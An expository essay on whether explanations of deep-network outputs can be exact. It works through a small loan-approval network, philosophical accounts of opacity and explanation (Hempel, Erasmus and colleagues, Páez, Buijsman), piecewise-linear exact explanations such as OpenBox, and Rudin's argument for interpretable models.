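# How far explanations of deep learning outputs can be exact

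## What a network computes and what it means to explain an output

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which programmers fit a very large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. The function takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a scan or the figures on a loan application, and computes other numbers from them using only multiplication, addition and a few other simple fixed operations, repeated many times. Anyone with a copy of the network can write out this arithmetic in full for any input, but the people who build networks can seldom say why one of them gave the output it did. The research field of explainable AI developed to supply these reasons. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such reasons can be exact or must be approximate and tailored to the person who asks, partly because they have different ideas of what an explanation is.

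### From input to decision

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it as a two-step function. It first multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs, and a network with many layers is called "deep". The designer chooses the number of layers and neurons, while training sets the weights and biases, together called the parameters.

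A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, a), which turns a negative total a into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without a bend like the one at 0 between layers, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The network's final output is a score, or logit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe it as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and a decision follows from checking whether the score is above some threshold. To turn a score z into a probability, programmers usually apply the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps 0 to one half, large positive scores towards 1 and large negative scores towards 0. With several classes, each has its own score, and the probability of a class is e raised to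 its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's score.

A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the standing example. A bank uses it to decide on loans. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1: income x1, savings x2, and x3, the backing of a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. There are two neurons in the middle and one score at the end:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

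h2 = max(0, x1 + x3 − 1)

z = 4·h1 + 4·h2 − 2

The bank approves the loan when z is above 0. The whole loan network has eleven parameters, including the two weights that are 0 (guarantor into h1, savings into h2).

For an applicant with the top value on everything, (1,1,1), both sums in the middle come to 1, so h1 = h2 = 1 and z = 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The probability is about 0.998 and the bank approves the loan. For an applicant with no income but the top value on the rest, (0,1,1), both sums come to 0, so h1 = h2 = 0 and z = −2. The probability is about 0.12 and the bank refuses. A third applicant, (0.6, 1, 0), shows the effect of the ReLU. Savings bring the first sum to 0.6, but with no guarantor the second is −0.4. The ReLU replaces −0.4 with 0, so z = 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 and the bank approves. Without the ReLU, the −0.4 would lower z to −1.2 and the bank would refuse.

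### Why inspection is not enough

Following the loan network's steps is nearly the same as finding a reason for its output. Both neurons rise above 0 only when the applicant has income plus something else. The input (0,1,1) has no income, so its score stays at −2.

The steps of a large network's computation are just as open to inspection, but they don't reveal the reason for its output. The image-recognition network VGG-16 takes in pictures of 50,176 pixels, as Samek and colleagues note, and language models have billions of parameters. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that such a network is mathematically fully transparent, since every weight can be read, but that nobody can interpret the resulting formula to see how its parts work together to produce the output. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone given the image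 and the weights could follow thousands of neurons through the layers and correctly predict the classification, but still not know why the network classified the image that way or how much each neuron contributed.

This condition is usually called opacity, and its usual definition comes from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys uses an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would leave us with "a mountain of computer tape" and no idea where in it to look for turbulence or temperature.

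The definition does not make clear which elements are relevant, a weakness that Beisbart (2021) presses in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide the process into a few large pieces, a scientist may well know them all, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Creel objects instead to Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. For a long program, that might take more than a lifetime, and even a reader who had enough time might not grasp how the steps combine. Beisbart therefore leaves elements out of the definition and calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This report uses the word in a similar sense, calling a network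 opaque when an expert who inspects it cannot say why it gives its output for an input.

The mention of an expert is deliberate, because people also call a system opaque when its owner keeps it secret or its users lack the training to read it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes "shallow opacity", where only the people subject to a system do not know what it does, from standard black-box opacity, where the analysts do not know either. Disclosure or training in statistics may remove shallow opacity, but neither would tell the analysts what the system does.

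Creel also distinguishes three kinds of knowledge an expert might lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran, on one machine with one set of data. An expert can have any of these without the others. When cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, for example, perfect knowledge of the algorithm and code will not reveal the fault, because it arose in that particular run. In trained networks, Creel is most concerned with the lack of functional transparency. We may know how every neuron works and how the training went without knowing what procedure the weights carry out.

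### Where opacity comes from

The philosopher Anders Søgaard draws a further distinction, between two kinds of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) compares it with others. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can give either type of reason for a diagnosis, saying that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour or that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

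Søgaard then asks which properties of deep networks are enough, each on its own, to make a model opaque. His five candidates are size, continuity (the network passes on continuous quantities instead of symbols), nonlinearity, instrumentality (nobody has assigned a meaning to the intermediate quantities) and incrementality (training uses small batches of data in a particular order). He tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone counts as transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Examples of transparent models are a small decision tree, which is a nest of if-then questions, and a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate pieces of evidence from each feature.

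Four of the five properties fail to explain inference-opacity. Small naive Bayes classifiers are continuous and easy to follow. Decision trees and income taxes with thresholds are nonlinear, and people can follow both. A tree that splits on mass, which is volume times density, is no harder to read for using a compound quantity that is not itself an input. A network's random starting weights could in principle happen to match exactly the parameters that another network reached by training. The two would be equally hard to read, so incremental training cannot be what makes them hard to read. Size does contribute to inference-opacity. If a short film review has four favourable words and two unfavourable ones, a classifier's verdict is easy to explain by saying that the four outweigh the two. If the review grows without limit, the explanation becomes too long for anyone to remember, even though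 the classifier still works the same way.

The loan network offers limited support for this. We can interpret it even though it is continuous and nonlinear and h1 and h2 came without labels.

How much does the test prove? It takes the properties one at a time, and one might suspect that the trouble comes from having them all together. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, say something of this kind, for they put the opacity of trained networks down to high dimensionality and nonlinearity along with the semi-random way in which training settles the weights. Søgaard replies that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, and admits that this is a bold hypothesis and no proof. There is something slippery in the reply. When a critic points to a long chain of ReLUs or a tangled compound variable, Søgaard answers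 that the length or the tangle is a matter of size, and by that standard almost any difficulty will be. A naive Bayes classifier and a deep network with a million parameters each are equally large, but one can at least go through the classifier feature by feature. So the positive finding, that size suffices, looks secure. That nothing else makes matters worse does not follow from it. (Søgaard also draws from it a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, which belongs to the case for approximation.)

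Training-opacity comes instead from incremental training, which is enough to cause it unless the order of the data is guaranteed to make no difference. Even a network with only two parameters may have had each of them adjusted by millions of examples, in an order that nobody recorded. Size alone is not enough, since each parameter of an enormous naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic that one can compute from the data.

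Even a full record might not help. In the usual method of training, gradient descent, the computer measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, a quantity known as the loss, and adjusts each weight by the rule

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight),

where ε is a small number, the learning rate. The slope depends on all the other weights at that moment, and the adjustment changes the slopes for the next step. Stein and Raidl argue that this feedback, with the sensitivity of training to its starting point and to its data, leaves the process hard to understand for people with complete access to it. They cite experiments in which changes to the distribution of the random starting weights moved the error on new data by up to 12%, and one in which such a change decided whether training settled down at all. That the recipe itself is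 no secret makes the situation odder. As Duede and Davey remark, students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves.

### Four questions that sound alike

The question "Why did the network produce that output?" can mean at least four different things, and an answer to one may be useless as an answer to another.

An applicant refused at (0,1,1) probably wants to know why that input led to that output. An auditor may want to know why the network behaves as it does in general, for example why having a guarantor never helps anyone without income. Samek and colleagues call the first sort of explanation local and the second global. They warn that the inputs that maximise a score, which are often used for global explanations, are little use for understanding a case near the boundary. A developer may ask why the network has these weights. Nobody trained the loan network,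 and its weights are round numbers picked for easy arithmetic, but for a trained network this is the question that training-opacity concerns. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise lists separately which features influenced one prediction, which have most influence on predictions overall, and which training examples most influenced a given prediction.

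The fourth question is why the output is correct, which people most often confuse with the first. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) gives the example of a network meant to tell cows from camels. Its training pictures showed cows in meadows and camels in deserts, so it learned to distinguish the backgrounds and ignore the animals. When it labels a cow standing on sand as a camel, we can explain the output well even though it is wrong.

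People can also have reason to trust a network whose outputs they cannot explain. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a graph can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring points match. Mathematicians run it on the 1,834 graphs behind the computer proof of the Four Colour Theorem, and it judges that all of them can be coloured this way. Its record gives them some reason to believe the result, but they do not know how it judged any of the graphs. Doboszewski and Elder defend this kind of trust in astronomy, provided that other methods supply independent checks, and compare it to the trust scientists have long placed in instruments whose workings they did not understand. Even if they are right that reliability does not need explanation, a network's reliability does not explain its outputs. The rest of this report covers only why a given network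 gives a given output for a given input.

### Exact or approximate, relative or not

Philosophers of science call what needs explaining the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. Here the explanandum is usually one output of a trained network, and it helps to specify whether that output is the score, the probability or the decision. A rise in score from −1 to 1 lifts the probability from 27% to 73% and reverses the bank's decision. An equal rise from 6 to 8 adds about a fifth of a percentage point to the probability and leaves the decision unchanged.

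An explanation is exact when its statements about the network hold without error over a stated range of inputs and what is being explained follows from them. It is approximate when it represents the computation with some error, even if no one has measured that error. It is context-relative when its adequacy depends on the question, the alternatives being considered or the person asking. Both exact and approximate explanations can be context-relative or not, and all four combinations occur in the loan network.

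One explanation of the output for (0,1,1) is that, with income at 0, neither middle neuron's sum can exceed 1 − 1 = 0, so both neurons give 0 and z is −2, whatever the values of savings and guarantor. This explanation is exact and involves no comparison, but it leaves out most of the network's behaviour. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) makes the general point that an explanation need not capture everything a model does, and that omission should not be confused with error. The explanation does have to include the range of the inputs, though, because if savings could go up to 2, the input (0,2,0) would give a score of 2 and it would be false.

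Someone might also ask why (1,1,1) scores 6 rather than −2. Compared with (0,1,1), which scores −2, only income differs, so it accounts for all 8 points. Compared with (1,0,0), which also scores −2, income is the same, so savings and guarantor together account for the 8 points. Both answers are exact, and which one is useful depends on the comparison the questioner had in mind.

An approximate explanation without such a comparison comes from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network. The plain weighted sum that best fits the loan network, by least squares and with all possible inputs counted equally, is 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 4.67. It conveys something true, that income counts for about twice as much as either of the others. But it gives (1,1,1) a score of 3.33 instead of 6, and for (0.6, 1, 0), whose loan the bank approved, it gives −0.27, which would mean refusal. (Counting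 all inputs equally was itself a choice, so even this explanation is not wholly free of context.)

Finally, we can use the surrogate to compare (1,1,1) with (0,1,1). It correctly identifies income as the source of the difference, but gives income an effect of 4 points, while the effect in the network is 8. This answer is both approximate and relative, as are many explanations in explainable AI. One method that Samek and colleagues describe replaces the network near a reference input with a linear function. Each feature's contribution is then its difference from the reference value times the sensitivity of the score to that feature. The contributions add up to the score only approximately, except where the network is linear, and a different reference input would give different contributions.

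People who write about explaining a network's outputs hold three different views. The first is that an exact explanation of every output is always available, because the network's own computation, written out in full, is one. The second is that a readable explanation of a large network's output is always approximate, because anything short and simple enough for a person to read must misrepresent the computation to some extent. The third is that an explanation is good or bad only relative to a question and an audience. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that an explanation's quality depends on the recipient, the recipient's goal and the circumstances.

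## The case that every output already has an exact explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give the fullest defence of the view that an exact explanation is always available. They think people who call networks unexplainable confuse having an explanation with understanding it. They argue that every output of any network, however large, has an explanation by the standards of four of the best-known accounts that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s.

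### Hempel's model applied to a network

The account of explanation most relevant to exactness is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means relating to laws), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. On this model, an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises (the explanans) explain its conclusion (the explanandum). Some premises state general laws and others state particular facts. All the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them with certainty, and the argument must rely on at least one of the laws. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that starts to move across a flat table. Magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals (the law) and someone has just brought a magnet close (the particular fact), so the bearing moves.

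The loan network's approval of the applicant (1,1,1) fits this pattern. The law-like premises are the equations for h1, h2 and z, along with the rule that the bank approves when z is above 0. The particular fact is that income, savings and guarantor all equal 1. It follows that h1 = h2 = 1 and z = 6, so the bank approves.

Erasmus and colleagues treat a real medical system in the same way. A team from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained an 18-layer image network on 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue into four categories of density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. On test images the network agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time, and in later use at the hospital 90% of the time. To explain why it put a given image in a given category, we list every weight and connection in the network and add the rule that it assigns an image to the most probable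 class. These are the law-like premises. The particular facts are the numbers that encode the image, and the category follows by arithmetic. (Their own list of premises also includes the output value, which would put the conclusion among the premises. The argument works without it, so the slip does no damage.)

The result is an exact explanation, but it is useless to a radiologist, who would have to read millions of premises and would learn nothing from them.

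### Whether complexity matters

Erasmus and colleagues accept that such explanations are hard to follow but deny that this makes them less explanatory. Their indefeasibility thesis holds that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a phenomenon follows from a law and some facts, and we replace the law with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it. The phenomenon still follows and the new premises are still laws, so Hempel's conditions still hold. In the case of the steel bearing, adding the magnet's distance, the friction of the table and the laws of motion would make the account harder to follow, but it would still be an explanation. By this reasoning, the output of a network with a billion weights can be explained in the same way as the loan network's, only with a longer derivation.

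Understanding does suffer. Erasmus and colleagues draw on recent philosophers of understanding, most of whom hold that understanding something requires both having an explanation of it and grasping that explanation, and that the grasping depends partly on the person. People can therefore explain things they do not understand, which Erasmus and colleagues consider a normal stage of learning. The same derivation may make sense to the engineer but mean nothing to the radiologist.

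The thesis is close to being true by definition, because Hempel set no limit on the number of premises. On other accounts of explanation, the number matters. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that networks are explainable on Hempel's model but argues that they are not on Philip Kitcher's unificationist model, according to which science explains by deriving many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws do this for the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. Explaining the mammogram network's outputs takes a huge number of premises, which yield only conclusions about images of breast tissue. Erasmus and Brunet replied, but Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, considers their treatment of Kitcher parasitic on their claim about Hempel. Prasetya suggests asking in what sense networks are explainable instead of whether they are, which seems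 sensible.

Even if we accept Hempel's model, irrelevant premises are a problem. A long-discussed example is "hexed salt", which dissolves in water just as other salt does. An argument that mentions the hex can still be valid, although the hex has nothing to do with the dissolving. Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse without destroying it, and that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. For a single output, though, much of that complexity can be irrelevant. When the bank refuses the applicant (0,1,1), both middle neurons are at 0, so changing the two output weights from 4 to 400 would leave the score at −2. The full derivation still lists those weights. In any ReLU network, the weights leading out of a neuron that is at 0 for a given input likewise have no effect on the output, and Hempel's model gives no reason to prefer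 a derivation that omits them.

### Interpretation by approximation or by isomorphism

If the problem is that an explanation is hard to understand, Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation, "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", which produces a new explanation from the original. A partial interpretation keeps the same explanandum (the thing being explained) but uses new premises or a simpler deduction. A total interpretation also changes the explanandum, for example by replacing an obscure variable v with "radiologically white tissue" wherever it occurs.

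An interpretation may also be local, covering only some of the outputs that the original explanation covered. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|. For positive inputs, we can explain its outputs with the simpler function f(x) = x.

Finally, the new explanation may be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative explanation replaces the network's function with a simpler one whose outputs are similar by some measure, such as squared difference. An isomorphic explanation keeps the structure of the original in a different form, so it loses nothing. It can still help, because people often understand only one of two equivalent statements, such as when the other is in a foreign language.

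Isomorphic interpretation is of most interest to anyone who wants an explanation to be both exact and readable. Erasmus and colleagues' main example is a decision tree trained to imitate the network. They note that trees can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and suggest that a close enough approximation is in effect an isomorphism. But even a very close approximation may disagree with the network about an applicant near the decision boundary. Their absolute-value network suggests a better candidate for an exact explanation. Its function consists of two linear pieces, x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones, and each piece is exact where it applies. Every ReLU network is likewise made up of linear pieces.

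### A ReLU network as a set of linear formulas

The only nonlinear step in the loan network is the ReLU. Once we know which neurons are above 0, the rest is a weighted sum. When both neurons are above 0, for example, the score is

4(x1 + x2 − 1) + 4(x1 + x3 − 1) − 2 = 8x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 10.

With two neurons there are four cases, and together they describe the network completely.

| Neurons above 0 | Where this happens | Score | The bank approves when |
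|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x3 ≤ 1 | −2 | never |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 + x3 ≤ 1 | 4x1 + 4x2 − 6 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x3 > 1 | 4x1 + 4x3 − 6 | x1 + x3 > 1.5 |
| both | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 + x3 > 1 | 8x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 10 | 2x1 + x2 + x3 > 2.5 |

The applicant (1,1,1) belongs in the last row, where the formula gives 8 + 4 + 4 − 10 = 6. This is a better explanation than the full derivation because it shows how each input affects the score for every applicant in that region, which contains a third of all possible applicants. An extra 0.1 of income adds 0.8 points, and an extra 0.1 of savings or guarantor adds 0.4. In the single weighted sum that best fits the whole network, all three effects are half as large.

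The formula is exact only within its region. At (0,0,0) it gives −10, while the network's score is −2. If we lower all three of the applicant's values together from 1, the formula matches the network until the values reach 0.5, where both give −2. Below 0.5, the formula's result keeps falling while the network's score stays at −2.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same rewriting is possible for every network whose activation functions consist of straight pieces. If we fix which piece each neuron is on, every layer becomes a weighted sum of the layer before, and we can multiply the layers together into one weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs that put the neurons on those pieces form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that a list of linear inequalities describes exactly. The paper's method, OpenBox,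 runs the network once on an input to see which piece each neuron is on, then multiplies the layers together without fitting anything.

Tests of OpenBox used small networks that distinguish two kinds of clothing in 784-pixel pictures. They compared it with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple surrogate to the network's behaviour around one input. LIME's surrogates gave roughly the network's probabilities on pictures of ankle boots and bags, but were far off on coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. OpenBox necessarily matched the network on every picture, since its formula is the network's own computation rearranged. A more informative test compared each picture's explanation with that of the picture most similar to it. For about half the pictures, OpenBox gave exactly the same explanation for both, because both lay in the same region, while LIME's explanations varied more.

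The explanations were exact but hard to read. The 784 coefficients for coats and pullovers formed a cluttered image. Chu and colleagues got clearer explanations, which highlighted the collar of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover, by training another network under constraints that favour a small number of non-negative weights. This network was almost as accurate as the first (86.7% on new pictures, against 86.8%). That is a good reason to build networks this way, but it does not help explain the first network.

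A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2^N regions, because each neuron has two pieces. Chu and colleagues counted far fewer. In a network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, they counted 266 regions, while the limit is about 4.2 million. In the clothing networks, which had 10 hidden neurons each, they counted 78 and 23, while the limit is 1,024. The numbers are this low partly because later neurons depend on earlier ones, so many combinations never occur. Having few inputs also limits the number of regions. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the plane along a line, and four lines can cut a plane into at most 11 regions, fewer than the 16 that 2^N allows. The counts are probably too low, however, because OpenBox collects regions by going through the training examples and would miss any region that contains none.

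The limit for a network with only 300 neurons is about 2 × 10^90 regions, so listing every region of a large network is infeasible. Explaining a single output requires only the region around that input. The more serious worry is that this region may be tiny. Chu and colleagues allow for a worst case in which every training example has its own region. The formula for a region would then be exact for its one training example, but we would learn almost nothing from it about any other.

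### Trees and language models

We can also write the loan network as a decision tree that checks whether x1 + x2 is above 1, then whether x1 + x3 is above 1. Each branch ends in one of the four formulas. Any ReLU network can be unrolled this way, with one test per neuron, although the number of branches may double with each test. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves that every network in a restricted class of three-layer networks computes the same function as some decision tree, and that every decision tree has an equivalent network in that class. A tree of height h can need 2^h − 1 neurons in the first layer, one for each test. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) treats each decision a network makes as a path through an equivalent tree.

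These trees are harder to read than the more familiar kind, because their questions may concern weighted sums of hundreds of inputs. In the familiar kind, each question concerns one feature, such as whether income is above 0.7. Such a tree can only approximate the slanting boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 in steps, however many questions it has. Erasmus and colleagues themselves report that trees trained to imitate useful networks tend to be very large.

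Language models are harder to explain exactly because some of their steps are curved rather than made of straight pieces. One such step is attention, which computes from the text how much each part of it should influence the others. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless finds a linear form for several language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Golden runs the model on a text and then freezes the nonlinear part of each step at the value it took on that text. Freezing the attention weights, for example, turns attention into a weighted sum. The whole computation then reduces to one matrix (a table of coefficients) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the numbers that represent each token by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about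 one in a million.

The linear form holds only for the exact text Golden computed it for, and not even for slight variations. For example, some of these models use a function that multiplies a number x by the logistic function of x, which is about 0.88 when x is 2. Freezing that factor gives the formula 0.88x, which is correct at 2. At 1 the formula gives 0.88, while the true value is 0.73. The formula is also wrong about the effect of small changes near 2, where the function rises at a rate of about 1.09, not 0.88.

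It is easy to match an output at a single point. Both 6x1 and 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 give the correct score of 6 for the applicant (1,1,1), and neither describes the loan network. Golden's coefficients are better candidates for an explanation because he builds them from quantities the model computed on that text, not because their error is tiny. For a version of Llama with about 3 billion parameters, each token's table has more than 9 million entries, so the explanation for a text of a few hundred tokens contains more numbers than the model has parameters. Golden finds that a few main directions in each table account for most of its effect, and that some of them correspond to recognisable words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words include "bridge", "Marin" and "most", which is the word the model predicts next. Keeping only those directions makes the explanation approximate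 again.

### Páez's objections

Páez argues that the claim that every output has a scientific explanation is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if it means that something, known or unknown, produced the output, and false if it means that somebody could always provide a text that truly describes where the output came from. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean texts, so Páez has to show that for networks the text is sometimes unavailable, untrue or not an explanation of Hempel's kind.

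Páez first argues that the derivation does not make sense of the connection between input and output. In a linear system we can consider the effect of each input separately, but in a network the effect of one input depends on all the others, so no single law-like statement can express the relationship. He is right that it takes more than one statement. The loan network needs four, one for each region, and within a region each input has a separate and constant effect. The remaining objection is that a large network has too many regions to survey and too many coefficients in each to interpret. That is true, but it concerns how well people understand the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues already concede that point, so anyone who thinks an explanation must produce understanding needs a further argument against them.

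Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights, and therefore that nobody can know whether the explanation is true. He gives two reasons: there is no direct access to the hidden layers, and many different sets of weights can produce equivalent networks. The second is easy to confirm. If we double the weights and the bias that lead into h1 and halve the weight that leads out of it, the loan network becomes

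h1 = max(0, 2x1 + 2x2 − 2)

z = 2·h1 + 4·h2 − 2

and every applicant still gets the same score. Someone who sees only applications and scores cannot tell which version the bank uses.

The bank can tell, because it has the weight file. Páez takes the problem from a textbook discussion of whether a large enough set of training data would rule out all but one setting of the parameters. That is a different question from whether a person can read the weights after training. Anyone with the file can look up each weight and check it by recalculating an output, which is why Duede could describe such networks as mathematically fully transparent. The objection does matter for people without the file, such as the customers of a company that keeps its model secret. Even for them it is weaker than it looks, because both versions of the loan network have the same four formulas. An outsider who can test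 small changes around (1,1,1) can work out the coefficients 8, 4 and 4 without knowing which version produced them.

The objection also fits badly with Páez's remark about Hempel's statistical model, which deals with events that laws make only probable. He rules out a statistical explanation that starts from the parameters because "the trained model does not behave stochastically". If so, the parameters and the input together determine the output, which is all the deduction needs. Earlier in the chapter, he says that no class of inputs will produce the correct decision every time, and that the same inputs may not lead to the same predictions. These earlier statements are consistent with his remark if they concern whether decisions are correct, or networks retrained on the same features. But then they do not bear on why one particular trained network gave the output it did.

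Páez's best objection is that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and denied that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts could count as one. Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a list, since it states that this weight is 1, that one is 4, and so on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network instantiates a law, and add that the proposal has little to do with what researchers in explainable AI do. They cite Prasetya for support, although he accepts that networks are explainable on Hempel's model.

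Part of this objection can be answered. "For every applicant with x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 + x3 > 1, the score is 8x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 10" is a general statement, unlike the particular fact that the weight from savings to h1 is 1. It covers unlimited cases, including applicants who will never exist, and it implies that the applicant (1,1,1) would have scored 4 with savings of 0.5. But it is still about one bank's network, and it would become false if the bank retrained that network. Páez calls a trained network a custom-made artefact, and in that respect its formula resembles a statement about one machine more than a law of physics.

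Defenders of the deductive model could respond by listing the weights among the particular facts, next to the applicant's income. Their general premises would then be the rules that hold for all networks of this type: a ReLU neuron outputs the larger of 0 and its weighted total, and a score above the threshold means approval. The deduction would still be valid. But these rules are definitions and arithmetic, not discoveries about nature, and it is doubtful that Hempel would have called them laws. So Erasmus and colleagues show that the output can always be deduced exactly, which is less than they claim if an explanation needs a law of nature.

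### Networks as mathematical objects

Erasmus and colleagues also apply two causal accounts of explanation. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model explains an event by the physical processes and interactions that led to it, as when two sound waves meet and cancel each other out. The new mechanists explain it by the parts of a mechanism and what each part does. Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of a network's layers as causal processes and the signals between neurons as causal interactions.

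Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because only numbers pass between neurons. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but he sees no way to match them with the mathematical operations, and a different run may use different circuits. He exaggerates the problem of matching, since engineers design processors so that their electrical states represent numbers in a known way. But he is right that the circuits would add nothing to an explanation of the bank's decision, which would have been the same on any working computer.

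Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees that networks are not causal systems. He regards them as software, and software as a specification of steps that many different machines can carry out. If a machine breaks down and prints the wrong score, we say that it failed to run the network correctly, not that the network has changed. Causal explanations therefore apply to the machine and not, strictly speaking, to the network. Buijsman argues that we can still explain an output, as mathematicians explain things, by showing how it depends on the input, meaning what the output would have been if the input had been different. We can usually find this out by running the program again with the other input. The loan network's four formulas give such answers for every applicant, without any assumption about causes or laws of nature.

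Hempel's model has an old problem that remains when we replace laws with mathematics. Schuster and Boge recall the standard example of a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but this does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. The same problem arises in the loan network. A score of 6 is possible only if both middle neurons are at 1, which is possible only if all three inputs are 1. We can therefore deduce from the score and the equations that the applicant has the highest possible income. This deduction is valid and its premises are true, but it obviously does not explain the applicant's income.

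Some philosophers try to exclude such cases by pointing out that a result usually fits many different starting points, but here only one input gives a score of 6. Buijsman answers instead that the steps of a program have an order. Any computer that runs the loan network must have the inputs before it can calculate h1 and h2, and h1 and h2 before it can calculate z. Changing the income changes the score, but overwriting the score at the end doesn't change the income. This seems enough to fix the direction of explanation for single outputs, but the direction comes from how programs run, not from the equations or Hempel's conditions.

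## The case that a readable explanation must be approximate

An exact explanation of a large network's output, whether a full derivation or the formula for one region, is usually too long to read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a shorter explanation will be false for some inputs.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", using "explanation" to mean a surrogate for the network. A completely faithful surrogate would give the same output as the network for every input, so we could use it instead and would never have needed the network. When a network really is too complicated to read, any readable surrogate must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

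Rudin imagines a surrogate model that is right about the network 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, and she concludes that we can trust neither the surrogate nor the network. That conclusion is too strong, because a bank that has both models can run them on a particular applicant and see whether they agree. This check doesn't show whether they agree for the same reason.

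COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, shows how an explanation can rely on different factors from the model it explains. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin answers that race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such scores use, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model that fits the effects of age and criminal history badly may therefore give race a weight that it does not have in COMPAS.

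A formula that fits every available case exactly can still differ from the network on other cases. Suppose each applicant in the bank's files has the same value for savings as for guarantor. The formula 8·max(0, x1 + x3 − 1) − 2 then matches the loan network's score for all of them exactly, even though it leaves out savings. But the network does use savings, and gives the applicant (1,1,0) a score of 2, while the formula gives −2.

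Rudin would like people to call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions we should stop explaining unreadable models and build readable ones. Her main example is a list of three rules that a computer learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors and is about as accurate on the same data. Rudin suggests a law that would ban unreadable models for certain decisions if an equally accurate readable one existed.

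Rudin argues that an equally accurate readable model is likely to exist because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She supports this argument with cases but doesn't present it as a proof. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, for instance, readable models did as well as the unreadable ones that the organisers had asked for.

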